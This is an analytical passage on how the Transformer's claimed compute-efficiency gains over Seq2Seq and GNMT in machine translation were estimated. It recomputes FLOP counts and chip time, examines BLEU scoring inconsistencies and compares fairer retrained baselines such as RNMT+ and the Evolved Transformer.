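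They describe 9.5 teraflop/s as an estimate of the chip's "sustained" capacity, which sounds like a speed after losses. The specifications suggest otherwise. NVIDIA gives the P100 a peak of 10.6 teraflop/s in single precision, the 32-bit arithmetic normal at the time, and NVIDIA's data sheet for a slower version of the card gives 9.3. The higher peak assumes that the chip runs at its boost clock. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists the core counts and clock speeds of all four chips whose speeds appear in the Transformer paper. Multiplying cores by clock speed by two operations per tick gives their peaks:

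| Chip | Speed assumed in the Transformer paper (teraflop/s) | Peak at base clock | Peak at boost clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (one of two chips on the board) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| K40 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| M40 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| P100 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.6 |

For three of the four chips, the assumed speed is close to the peak at the base clock. The K40's is 14 per cent below that peak, but it is still more than twice the fastest speed that Shazeer and colleagues had measured on that chip a few months earlier. Shazeer co-wrote both papers. All four speeds allow much less than is normal for time the chip spends waiting.

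The operation counts support this reading. They imply that the chips ran at 41 per cent of 9.5 teraflop/s for the big Transformer and 28 per cent for the base model; OpenAI's figure of 33 per cent lies between the two. Epoch AI's count is a little low because its worked example gives each attention head 64 numbers per token as input, whereas each head takes all 1,024 in Vaswani and colleagues' equations. Correcting this removes nearly all of the gap between 7.0 × 10^18 and 9.4 × 10^18.

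### Two figures for GNMT, and what a K80 is

For GNMT the published figures are 49 times apart: 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs in the Transformer paper and 6.9 × 10^21 in OpenAI's survey. Both start from the 96 K80s that Wu and colleagues report. The first figure is six days of chip time at 2.8 teraflop/s:

96 × 6 × 86,400 × 2.8 × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^20

OpenAI used nine days because GNMT's final stage of training took about three more. It also scaled up the result to estimate the compute for a different model, the one Google put into its translation service. That model had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data but, by OpenAI's account, went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100), or about 32.

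The larger figure can't be used for a comparison on newstest2014 because the production model isn't the one that scored 39.92. It may also be far too high. Shazeer and colleagues list the production English-French model at six days on 96 K80s, the same as the benchmark model. But Wu and colleagues write that they trained their production models for more steps, so the two papers are hard to reconcile.

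Without the factor of 32, OpenAI and the Transformer paper use the same speed per K80, 2.8 teraflop/s. OpenAI's figure comes from taking 8.5 teraflop/s at 33 per cent utilization. But the two sources disagree about what a K80 is. NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator* describes a board carrying two identical GPUs, each with 2,496 cores and a base clock of 560 MHz. Each GPU peaks at 2.8 teraflop/s. The board peaks at 5.6 in NVIDIA's data sheet for the K80 and K40, and at 8.74 with the boost clock in NVIDIA's product overview. So 2.8 teraflop/s can mean either the peak of one GPU or about a third of the whole board's boosted peak.

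Given the other three speeds in the table, Vaswani and colleagues probably meant the speed of one chip, with no discount. That also fits GNMT's setup. Wu and colleagues ran 12 copies of the model, each spread over eight GPUs, typically in a single machine, for a total of 96 GPUs. If those were 96 chips and not 96 boards, a realistic figure for the six days at 33 per cent utilization would be about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOPs.

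### The 61-fold figure with one method on both sides

The calculations here are this reference's own, with inputs from the original papers and OpenAI's survey. Like the published estimate, they include all five networks in the Seq2Seq ensemble and count the base Transformer's training only up to the point, 20 per cent of the way through, where it matched the ensemble.

With chip time on both sides, the inputs are as follows. Each Seq2Seq network trained for about ten days on eight GPUs, which OpenAI took to be K20s with a peak of 3.5 teraflop/s. The base Transformer trained for half a day on eight P100s at 9.5 teraflop/s. Utilization is 33 per cent for both. In teraflop/s-days:

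Seq2Seq ensemble: 5 × 10 × 8 × 3.5 × 0.33 = 462

Base Transformer, to the crossing point: 0.20 × 0.5 × 8 × 9.5 × 0.33 = 2.5

The ratio is 184. The assumed utilization cancels, so any value gives the same ratio if it applies to both systems. The published calculation applies the 0.33 utilization only to the numerator, which makes its ratio a third as large. Using the P100's boosted peak of 10.6 would reduce the ratio from 184 to about 165.

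Counting operations takes a few more steps. Sutskever and colleagues give each network 384 million parameters. Of these, 160 million are the English embedding table and 80 million the French one, and neither involves multiplication. The encoder has 32 million weights and the decoder another 32 million. The output layer, which scores all 80,000 French words at every position, has 80 million. An English word therefore meets 32 million weights and a French word 112 million. One pass through the training data comes to:

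English: 304 million words × 32 million weights = 0.97 × 10^16

French: 348 million words × 112 million weights = 3.90 × 10^16

The sum is 4.87 × 10^16. Multiplying it by 6 FLOPs and 7.5 passes gives 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPs for one network and 1.1 × 10^19 for five. The base Transformer's full run took 9.1 × 10^17 FLOPs, and a fifth of that is 1.8 × 10^17. The five networks therefore took about 60 times as much compute as a fifth of the Transformer's run. Replacing the 6 with Epoch AI's multiplier of 7 for recurrent networks would raise the ratio to about 70.

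| Method | Seq2Seq ensemble (FLOPs) | Base Transformer to the same score (FLOPs) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 61 |
| Chip time, 33% utilization for both | 4.0 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 185 |
| Operation count for both | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 60 |

The published figure of 61 almost exactly matches the operation-count result, but by luck: both of its inputs are about 3.6 times too high, so the errors cancel. The Transformer estimate makes no allowance for utilization, and the Seq2Seq estimate assumes 33 per cent utilization, which is far too high. Sutskever and colleagues' chips could have done 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs in ten days at full speed, and the network needed 2.2 × 10^18, so utilization was about 9 per cent.

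Most of that waste came from splitting the network across chips. On a single GPU the program processed 1,700 words a second, at 22 per cent utilization. On eight GPUs it processed 6,300 words a second, less than four times as many, and utilization fell to 10 per cent. Training each network on one GPU would have taken 33 days and required the same arithmetic, but the chip-time factor would have been 77 instead of 185.

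OpenAI's operation count for Seq2Seq contains two mistakes, so its result of 0.085 petaflop/s-days does not confirm the chip-time figure of 0.093, despite being close to it. OpenAI evaluated (348M + 304M) words × 0.380 GF × 2 × 3 × 7.5 as 7,300 petaflops (here meaning 10^15 FLOPs, not a speed), but the expression comes to about 11,100. The 0.380 is also roughly the full parameter count, so for every word the formula includes operations for both embedding tables and for the other language's half of the network. The corrected count is 0.025 petaflop/s-days, a little over a quarter of the chip-time figure, which is outside the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI was aiming for.

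Whether 60 or 185 is the better answer depends on what one wants to measure. Hernandez and Brown define efficiency in FLOPs and explicitly exclude gains from better use of the chips, so the answer by their definition is 60. The 185 figure includes those gains, which were much of the Transformer's appeal. It compares how much chip capacity each team occupied, adjusted for the P100's higher peak speed.

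Chen and colleagues found the same mismatch between operation count and chip time when they ran a large Transformer and a modernized recurrent model, RNMT+, on identical hardware (P100s). The recurrent model needed 10 per cent fewer FLOPs for a forward pass on each sentence pair, 28.1 billion against 31.2 billion. But it processed only 30 training examples a second on each chip, against 50 for the Transformer, so it used about 1.7 times as much chip time per example.

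### The 9-fold figure

The comparison with GNMT is less certain because it depends on whether the 96 K80s were single chips or boards. If they were single chips, the 9-fold figure assumes full speed for both systems and holds as an estimate of chip time. If they were boards, GNMT's compute figure already includes a reduction for running below full speed, while the Transformer's does not, and the factor should be about 27. Either way, the Transformer paper's 1.4 × 10^20 covers only the first six days of GNMT's training, although the score of 39.92 depends on the three days that followed. Including those three days, assuming the same hardware, raises the factor from 9 to 13 for single chips and from 27 to 40 for boards.

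An operation count points the other way. Shazeer and colleagues give GNMT 214 million multiply-adds per timestep, and Wu and colleagues describe a first stage of two million steps with 128 sentence pairs each. Assuming 30 tokens per sentence, that is:

6 × 214 million × 2 million × 128 × 30 = 9.9 × 10^18

The big Transformer matched GNMT after 68 per cent of 9.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, or 6.4 × 10^18. The factor is then only about 1.5, again by this reference's own estimate. That is too low because it omits GNMT's final stage, in which the program drew 15 sample translations for each sentence over 400,000 steps. This stage may well have taken more arithmetic than everything before it, but even if it quadrupled GNMT's total, the factor would be about 6. Much of the Transformer's advantage over GNMT seems to have come from using its chips more efficiently, and rather less from needing fewer operations.

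### What a final-run count leaves out

Each of these figures covers one successful training run, or five for the Seq2Seq ensemble. They exclude runs that crashed or diverged, and trial runs used to choose the model's size, learning rate and other settings.

Exploratory experiments can use far more compute than the run reported in the results table. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, used over 250,000 GPU-hours for several hundred experiments with English-German translation. The base Transformer's final run took 96 GPU-hours. In their Transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues report 18 variants of the base model, each trained for the full 100,000 steps on English-German. If these variants used as much compute as the base model on average, together they used 18 times as much. According to a footnote, one author evaluated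 "countless" more. Automated architecture search, which produced the later Evolved Transformer, can make the difference even larger.

Including trial runs would change the efficiency factor only if the newer team used more compute on them, relative to its final run, than the older team did. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this for Seq2Seq and the Transformer. Epoch AI advises against counting trial runs, partly because papers seldom report them and partly because someone reproducing the system needs only the final recipe. Excluding them is reasonable when estimating the compute needed to use a known method, but less suitable when estimating the compute needed to find it.

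The FLOP count also does not account for numerical precision. A 16-bit FLOP counts the same as a 32-bit one, though chips can often perform 16-bit operations much faster. AnandTech lists the P100 at 21.2 teraflop/s in half precision, twice its single-precision speed. Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Epoch AI adjusts for this. The omission hardly affects the 61-fold and 9-fold figures, because the peak speeds behind them are all for single precision. It matters more for later systems, because a team that switches a Transformer from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic might halve its training time without changing its efficiency by this measure.

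## BLEU as the fixed score

A fixed-score comparison also requires that a given score reflect the same translation quality in both systems. The 61-fold estimate depends on when the base Transformer matched Seq2Seq's 34.81 BLEU, but each team scored its own system. If one team's method gives higher scores for the same translations, the Transformer actually matched Seq2Seq earlier or later than estimated. Even with identical scoring, two systems with equal BLEU may not translate equally well.

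### One translation, several scores

BLEU counts matching runs of words, so the score depends on how the text is split into words. A program called a tokenizer does this before scoring, separating punctuation from words and sometimes cutting the words themselves. Suppose a system writes *l'enfant* ("the child") where the reference has *l'homme* ("the man"). This is a single mismatch if the tokenizer keeps contractions whole, but if it cuts at the apostrophe, *l'* matches and only the noun doesn't, so the same wrong translation gets a higher score.

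Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much such choices matter. Post scored one 2017 WMT system's output in twelve translation directions with three treatments of the text: a standard tokenizer that researchers run themselves, the same tokenizer with compound words split, and the tokenizer inside WMT's official scoring script. The highest and lowest scores for each direction differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by about 1 on average. The gap was largest for German to English, where the system scored 31.2 with the first treatment and 33.0 with the last.

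Post did not test English to French, but other papers show gaps of the same size on newstest2014. Sutskever and colleagues rescored the best English-French entry from the 2014 contest and got 37.0, compared with 35.8 on WMT's website. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives both kinds of score for an improved version of Seq2Seq, and *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) gives both for two big Transformers trained on different data.

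| System | BLEU, researchers' tokenization | BLEU, WMT's tokenization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2014 contest entry (phrase-based) | 37.0 | 35.8 | 1.2 |
| Luong and colleagues, ensemble of eight | 37.5 | 36.6 | 0.9 |
| Ott and colleagues, WMT data | 43.2 | 41.4 | 1.8 |
| Ott and colleagues, WMT and web data | 42.1 | 40.9 | 1.2 |

WMT's tokenization gives the lower score every time, but the difference varies from 0.9 to 1.8 points, so subtracting a constant can't convert one kind of score into the other.

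Post also tried to identify the settings used in some influential papers. For GNMT and the Transformer, Post concluded that the researchers had tokenized the reference themselves, but could not tell whether the scoring was case-sensitive. Seq2Seq is not on Post's list, but Sutskever and colleagues report case-sensitive scores, computed on tokenized text with a script called multi-bleu. Google's team used the same script for GNMT. All three systems' scores therefore seem to belong in the left-hand column of the table, and the full 1.8-point gap probably does not apply to comparisons among them.

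The uncertainty about capitals is smaller. When Post ignored capitals in translations out of English, scores with the standard tokenizer rose by between 0 and 0.5 points. The effect may well be similar for French. Other differences in preparation could still affect the scores, since these mistakes are easy to make. For example, an early version of Post's own workflow altered the reference text and shifted scores by half a point.

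English-German scores are also harder to compare because the 2014 test set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many papers don't specify which they used.

Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the test set, applies WMT's tokenizer and prints a line recording every setting. Researchers supply only their system's plain output and never handle the reference translation. This makes new comparisons much more reliable, but rescoring an old system requires the translations it originally produced. Sutskever and colleagues could rescore the 2014 contest entry only because its output was available to download.

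### From BLEU points to compute

The effect of a scoring error on the efficiency factor depends on how steep the newer system's learning curve is. The base Transformer had 34.8 BLEU after 20 per cent of its run and 38.1 at the end. That is a gain of 3.3 points while compute grew fivefold, or by log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings:

3.3 ÷ 2.32 = 1.42 points per doubling

At that rate, a scoring discrepancy of Δ points is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the compute by 2^(Δ/1.42). For 1.8 points, that factor is 2^1.27, or about 2.4.

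If the Transformer team's scoring would have given the Seq2Seq ensemble 36.6 BLEU instead of 34.8, the Transformer would have needed 2.4 times as much compute to match it, and the efficiency factor would be 25 instead of 61. An equal discrepancy in the other direction would raise the factor to about 147. A half-point error is more plausible given what the papers disclose, and it would multiply or divide the factor by 1.3. Seq2Seq's score is known to be case-sensitive, so a mismatch in case sensitivity could only have favored the Transformer, and correcting a half-point mismatch would lower the factor from 61 to about 48. For GNMT, the mismatch could go either way, so the same error could change the 9-fold figure to 7 or 11.

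The rate of 1.42 points per doubling is rough because it comes from only two scores. Learning curves usually flatten, so the Transformer was probably gaining more than 1.42 points per doubling when it passed Seq2Seq, and a small scoring error there would correspond to less compute than the formula gives. The final score of 38.1 came from averaging saved copies of the model, which could have the opposite effect. If the score at 20 per cent came from a single copy, some of the 3.3-point rise is due to averaging rather than training. If averaging accounted for half a point, the rate would fall to 1.2 points per doubling, and a 1.8-point discrepancy would correspond to a factor of 2.8 in compute.

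Both points also come from a single run. A separate run designed to stop at 20 per cent might have scored higher there, which would lower the rate. One can check the rate against the big Transformer, though the Transformer paper gives two scores for that model, 41.8 in the results table and 41.0 in the text. Ott and colleagues list it at 41.0, and the values in brackets below also use the lower score.

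| Part of the Transformer results | Gain in BLEU | Doublings of compute | Points per doubling | Compute factor for 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 20% to 100% of its run | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Big model, 68% to 100% of its run | 1.9 (1.1) | 0.6 | 3.4 (1.9) | 1.4 (1.9) |
| End of base run to end of big run | 3.7 (2.9) | 2.8 | 1.3 (1.0) | 2.6 (3.3) |

The last row compares two finished models, both with averaged weights, and roughly agrees with the first. The middle row is odd because a network seldom improves so fast in the last third of its training. One possible explanation is that the final score benefits from averaging twenty saved copies and the score at 68 per cent does not, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Across the three rows, a 1.8-point discrepancy corresponds to a factor of somewhere between 1.4 and 3.3.

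Near the end of a run, the conversion can become impossible. If GNMT's 39.92 were 1.8 points too low by the Transformer team's scoring, the threshold would be 41.7. With a final score of 41.8, the big Transformer would reach that threshold only at the very end of its run, and the 9-fold figure would drop to about 6. With a final score of 41.0, it would never reach the threshold, so no factor could be calculated.

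Chance also affects scores. Google's team trained eight GNMT models that differed only in their random elements. Before the last stage of training, they averaged 38.95 BLEU and the best scored 39.37. At the base Transformer's rate of improvement, gaining those 0.4 points takes 1.2 times as much compute. The GNMT threshold of 39.92 is also an average over eight models, but the point at which the Transformer crosses it comes from a single run.

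### Words outside the vocabulary

Seq2Seq could produce only 80,000 different French words, and for any other word it output the placeholder UNK. One sample translation that Sutskever and colleagues printed begins with "Ulrich UNK" where the reference has "Ulrich Hackenberg". Besides the missing word itself, an UNK in the middle of a sentence spoils two word pairs, three runs of three words and four runs of four. The Transformer did not have this handicap, because its vocabulary consisted of 32,000 word fragments, from which it could assemble a rare surname.

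Luong and colleagues, who included all three Seq2Seq authors, found a simple way to recover part of this loss. They first ran an alignment program over the training data to match each French word with its corresponding English word. They then trained networks much like Seq2Seq to output placeholders that also gave the relative position of the corresponding English word. After translation, a separate program looked up that English word in a dictionary and replaced the placeholder with the word's translation. If the dictionary had no entry, the program copied the English word unchanged, which is often right for names.

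This added between 1.6 and 2.8 BLEU. Ensembles gained more than single networks because they were better at locating the right English word, and systems with smaller vocabularies gained more because they had more gaps to fill. The ensemble most like Seq2Seq's, with eight networks and 80,000 French words, rose from 35.6 to 37.5.

If the original Seq2Seq ensemble had gained the same 1.9 points, it would have scored about 36.7. By the conversion above, the base Transformer would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to match it, and the efficiency factor would have fallen by more than half, to about 24. This minor repair would hardly have changed the ensemble's training compute, because the networks were similar and the dictionary lookup took place after translation.

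The 61-fold figure is still valid, because the ensemble did score 34.81 with its placeholders, and better handling of rare words is real progress in translation. But that progress began before the Transformer. Google's team had already compared vocabularies in GNMT. A version with 80,000 whole French words, which copied unknown words from the source, scored 37.90, while a version with 32,000 word fragments scored 38.95. The 61-fold figure therefore combines advances in network design and vocabulary, and should not be credited entirely to attention.

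Post points out a related error: a team could inflate its score by accidentally replacing rare words with UNK in the reference as well, so that the placeholders match. When Post did this deliberately for English to Finnish, the score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Seq2Seq's score does not have this problem, since Sutskever and colleagues state that the model lost credit whenever the reference contained a word outside the vocabulary.

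### BLEU and human judges

Even perfectly consistent BLEU scores would only measure overlap with one reference translation. GNMT is an example of how BLEU and translation quality can diverge. Its last stage of training used reinforcement learning to favor translations that scored well on a metric similar to BLEU. Google's team then asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 test sentences from 0 ("completely nonsense") to 6 (perfect). The GNMT rows are for ensembles of eight models.

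| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system of 2014 | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| GNMT before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| GNMT after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to GNMT raised both BLEU and the human rating substantially. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by another 0.81 points, while the human rating fell by 0.02, effectively no change. Google's team offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match what people value. Because of their doubts, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

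This matters for the 9-fold figure because its threshold of 39.92 is GNMT's score after reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the single models averaged 38.95. If people cannot see the difference, the lower score is arguably the better threshold. It also matches the compute estimate of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, which covers only the six days of training before reinforcement learning. The big Transformer would have passed 38.95 earlier, raising the efficiency factor to roughly 11 to 17, depending on which of the rates above applies.

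Other researchers have compared BLEU with human judgement across many systems. The 2022 report on WMT's metrics task, which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites, had "Stop using BLEU" in its title and recommended neural metrics as better and more robust. The best known of these, COMET, is a neural network that uses the source, the translation and the reference to predict how a human would rate the translation. It was trained on ratings collected at earlier WMT contests.

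Learned metrics did less well in the 2025 results. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic metrics predicted which of two translation systems human judges preferred, and with how much confidence. Scores were averaged over 14 language pairs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The language model GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.849. The 2022 version of COMET scored 0.709, below BLEU's 0.770, and a control metric that used only the source text scored 0.509.

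Part of the reason was that some teams had tuned their systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems that were probably not tuned this way, COMET rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. They could not fully explain why BLEU did so well, but noted that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied. They warned developers against judging a system by any metric used in its training. GNMT is an early example, since its reinforcement learning used a relative of BLEU.

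They also estimated how large a difference in BLEU has to be to be meaningful. At 0.87 points, one can be 80 per cent confident that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be an accident of which sentences are in the test set. For 80 per cent confidence that human judges would also find a significant difference in the same direction, the gap has to be 3.0 points. The base Transformer gained only 3.3 points in the last four fifths of its training, and at that rate a gain of 3.0 points takes 4.3 times as much compute. The estimate is based on 2025 systems, which were far better than those of 2014 to 2017, and English-French was not among the language pairs, so 3.0 is only a guide here. Still, it suggests that BLEU can only loosely locate the point of equal quality on a learning curve.

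### Thresholds based on human ratings or learned metrics

An efficiency factor uses a score only to identify when two systems translate equally well, so the score's units don't matter. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) reports that differences between systems are about five times as large on one version of COMET as on BLEU, but stretching a scale moves the learning curve and the threshold together and leaves the factor unchanged. The choice of metric matters because some metrics rank systems in the order that people would more reliably than others. For the same reason, the paper rejects converting all metrics to a single scale by simple rescaling.

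Human ratings would avoid the problems with tokenizers and would not reward a system for being tuned to BLEU. Raters would penalize a missing surname by how much it bothered them. But ratings are slow to collect. Rating 500 sentences at each of twenty points on a learning curve takes 10,000 judgements, even with one judge per sentence. The same judges would also have to rate the older system's output, because different groups may use the scale differently. Judges also make mistakes. Google's team published a GNMT-era example in which a phrase-based translation with grammatical errors and a changed meaning received the top score of 6.

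A learned metric takes little enough compute to run on every saved copy of a model, and researchers do not have to tokenize the reference for it. The 2022 version of COMET would have another advantage for scoring Seq2Seq, GNMT and the Transformer, because it did not exist yet and none of the three teams could have tuned a system to it. It is harder to predict how a learned metric would treat a sentence containing UNK, since that is not an ordinary translation error. Good references matter for any metric that uses them, but Lavie and colleagues found that poor ones hurt BLEU much more than COMET. BLEU's agreement with human judges was 0.15 lower for languages with weak references than for those with strong ones, while COMET's was 0.04 lower.

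Language models that judge translations without a reference avoid that dependence, and they no longer need to be very large. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. The 2026 WMT report on automated evaluation, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), also describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators" in its title.

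Changing the metric would not correct the compute estimates or settle whether to use an ensemble as the baseline. It also would not show whether a model had seen the test sentences during training, which is mainly a concern with general-purpose language models. Flat learning curves would still be a problem with human ratings.

Calculating the factor with two unrelated metrics would be a useful check. If the base Transformer matched the Seq2Seq ensemble after 10 per cent of its training run by COMET, rather than 20 per cent as it did by BLEU, the published compute figures would give a factor of about 121 instead of 61, with no change to either system.

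## Retraining old and new systems under the same conditions

A ratio of two published results credits the newer method with everything that changed between them. Seq2Seq and the Transformer differ in architecture, but they also differ in most of the other choices that go into training a translation system:

| | Seq2Seq (2014) | Base Transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 million sentence pairs | 36 million sentence pairs |
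| Vocabulary | 160,000 English and 80,000 French whole words | 32,000 word fragments |
| Optimizer | plain gradient descent | Adam |
| Label smoothing | no | yes |
| Model scored | five networks, predictions averaged | one network, weights averaged over late copies |

The optimizer is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all the weights, while Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to its past gradients. Label smoothing trains the network to give each word in the human translation a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the other words in the vocabulary, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident.

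Even a trivial choice can greatly affect a system's score. Sutskever and colleagues found that reversing the order of the English input words raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU, with no extra computation. They called their finished system, which scored 34.81, "relatively unoptimized", so the same architecture could probably have scored much higher.

### Three times as much data

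Luong and colleagues trained networks much like Seq2Seq on both corpora, so their scores give some idea of what the extra data was worth:

| System | 12 million pairs, 40,000 French words | 36 million pairs, 80,000 French words | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 30.4 | 31.5 | 1.1 |
| Six-layer network, placeholders replaced | 32.7 | 33.1 | 0.4 |
| Ensemble of eight | 34.1 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
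| Ensemble of eight, placeholders replaced | 36.9 | 37.5 | 0.6 |

The vocabulary doubled along with the data, so the gains of 1.1 and 1.5 points reflect both changes. The gains shrink to 0.4 and 0.6 when missing words are looked up in a dictionary, probably because the lookup makes up for much of the harm from a small vocabulary. Tripling the data therefore seems to add about half a point. If Seq2Seq had scored half a point higher for the same compute, the 61-fold factor would be about 48.

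It is less clear whether the compute would have stayed the same. Luong and colleagues describe eight passes through the data and 10 to 14 days of training. At their speed of 5,400 words a second, eight passes take 11 days on the smaller corpus but would take about a month on the larger one, so the networks with more data were probably trained for only two or three passes. If they were trained for all eight, they used three times as much compute to gain that half point, and a baseline trained that way would have raised the factor.

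The Transformer's larger corpus can't have helped it much by the time it matched Seq2Seq. It probably reached that point within its first pass through the data, and the same number of tokens would be at most 1.6 passes through Seq2Seq's corpus. Seeing some sentences twice in that smaller corpus would hardly have slowed the Transformer down.

GNMT already used word fragments and the 36 million pairs, so neither difference affects the 9-fold figure. The differences in training technique do.

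### A recurrent network with the Transformer's training techniques

To compare an old method with a new one fairly, researchers can retrain both on the same data, with the same vocabulary and scoring and a similar amount of tuning. Chen and colleagues at Google came close to this in 2018 with RNMT+, a modified version of GNMT. They added label smoothing, attention with several heads working in parallel, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range. They also made every encoder layer read the sentence in both directions and switched to synchronous training, in which all the chips finish their share of a batch before the weights change.

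"The Best of Both Worlds" (Chen et al., 2018) compares RNMT+, the Transformer and the convolutional system ConvS2S, all trained in the same software on the same 36.3 million English-French sentence pairs, split into the same word fragments. None of these models used weights averaged over saved checkpoints. Each of their scores is the mean of 21 successive evaluations after the model stopped improving. For GNMT, the paper quotes the published score from before reinforcement learning.

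| System | BLEU | Passes through the data | GPU-hours | Operations (big Transformer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | – | – | – |
| Base Transformer | 39.43 | 20.7 | 1,440 | 0.50 |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 62.2 | 14,016 | 3.8 |
| Big Transformer | 40.73 | 8.3 | 1,920 | 1 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 8.5 | 3,840 | 0.92 |

The GPU-hours are the training time multiplied by the number of chips, and the last column is the FLOPs in a forward pass multiplied by the number of passes.

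The big Transformer was 1.8 points ahead of GNMT, and RNMT+ was 0.3 points ahead of the big Transformer. On English-German, the big Transformer beat GNMT by 3.3 points and RNMT+ beat it by 3.8. The 0.3-point lead could be luck, since the best of Google's eight GNMT models had beaten their average by 0.4, but RNMT+, a recurrent network, was no worse than the Transformer.

RNMT+ also used 8 per cent fewer operations than the Transformer, so at 40.73 BLEU the Transformer saved no arithmetic compared with a recurrent network trained by similar methods. It did save chip time, as it seems to have done against GNMT. RNMT+ took about five days on 32 GPUs, and the Transformer took about as long on 16.

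These results apply only to the models' final scores. Chen and colleagues' big Transformer had feed-forward layers twice as wide as the original's, and a large model uses a lot of compute to reach a modest score. The base Transformer finished above GNMT's score with about half the operations of either large model. The final scores don't show how early in training RNMT+ passed 38.95, or how much compute a smaller version would have needed, so the Transformer may still have had an advantage at that threshold.

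To see which techniques mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points and the big Transformer lost 0.2. With a single attention head, RNMT+ lost 0.6 and the Transformer lost 0.9. Going back to asynchronous training, as in GNMT, lowered RNMT+'s score by 1.3 points and made the Transformer's training break down. Neither model could be trained without layer normalization. At the base Transformer's rate of 1.42 points per doubling of compute, changing only how the chips coordinate their updates made about as much difference to RNMT+ as nearly doubling its compute.

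A hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, while the opposite combination scored 39.92. Any advantage the Transformer had over recurrence here was in encoding the source sentence, and it was slightly worse at generating the translation.

A measure of progress between 2016 and 2017 should credit the Transformer with the techniques that RNMT+ borrowed from it, because a team in 2016 did not have that combination. Those techniques should be left out when estimating the gain from replacing recurrence with attention, and the 9-fold figure can't be used to estimate this.

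In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues also report that the original Transformer scores came from a script that retokenizes the text, although Post had concluded that the Transformer team used its own tokenization. Two of the Transformer's creators, Niki Parmar and Llion Jones, worked on the 2018 paper, so its account is probably right. If so, the published GNMT and Transformer scores came from different scripts. Chen and colleagues also found that some common clean-up steps after translation added about 0.6 BLEU by themselves, and they left those steps out for every model.

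### How far tuning alone goes

A fair comparison also needs equal tuning, and Britz and colleagues measured how much tuning can change a recurrent network's score. Their baseline, a plain English-German system with two-layer networks and attention, scored 21.8 BLEU on the 2013 test set. They then changed one setting at a time and trained each version four times.

Most reasonable changes had small effects. Making the word vectors 16 times as long changed the score by less than half a point. A different type of recurrent cell added 0.4 points, two more decoder layers added 0.6, and another form of attention added 0.7. A well-tuned beam search scored 1.1 points higher than always taking the most probable next word. All the large effects were harmful. Without attention, the score fell to between 10 and 12, and an eight-layer decoder without shortcut connections scored 1.4.

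On the 2014 test set, combining the best settings raised the score only to 22.19, from 22.03 for the best version with a single change. The combined system scored 2.4 points below GNMT and about 5 below the base Transformer. Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation*, gained more from depth by also stacking layers within each time step, which added 1.5 points on average to a strong shallow network.

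Ordinary tuning therefore can't explain the gap between recurrent networks and the Transformer. RNMT+ closed it, but used techniques outside Britz and colleagues' search and more than five times as many parameters as their model. Tuning can still distort a comparison. Britz and colleagues list a recurrent system from the public toolkit OpenNMT at 19.34 BLEU, nearly three points below their own. Anyone who used it as the baseline would have credited the newer method with those points too.

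### The Evolved Transformer at five sizes

The best-documented comparison at several model sizes is between two versions of the Transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an automated search for a better design. The search program started with the original Transformer, made random changes to it, trained the resulting models and made further variants of the best ones. The best design it found adds wide convolutions to the lower part of each block.

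They then trained both designs on English-German at five sizes, with the same code and data and on the same type and number of chips that the Transformer's creators had used. They trained each model 10 to 15 times and averaged the scores.

| Transformer parameters (millions) | Transformer BLEU | Evolved Transformer parameters (millions) | Evolved Transformer BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
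| 7.0 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8 | 27.3 | 47.9 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1 | 27.7 | 64.1 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8 | 28.5 | 131.2 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210.4 | 28.8 | 221.7 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

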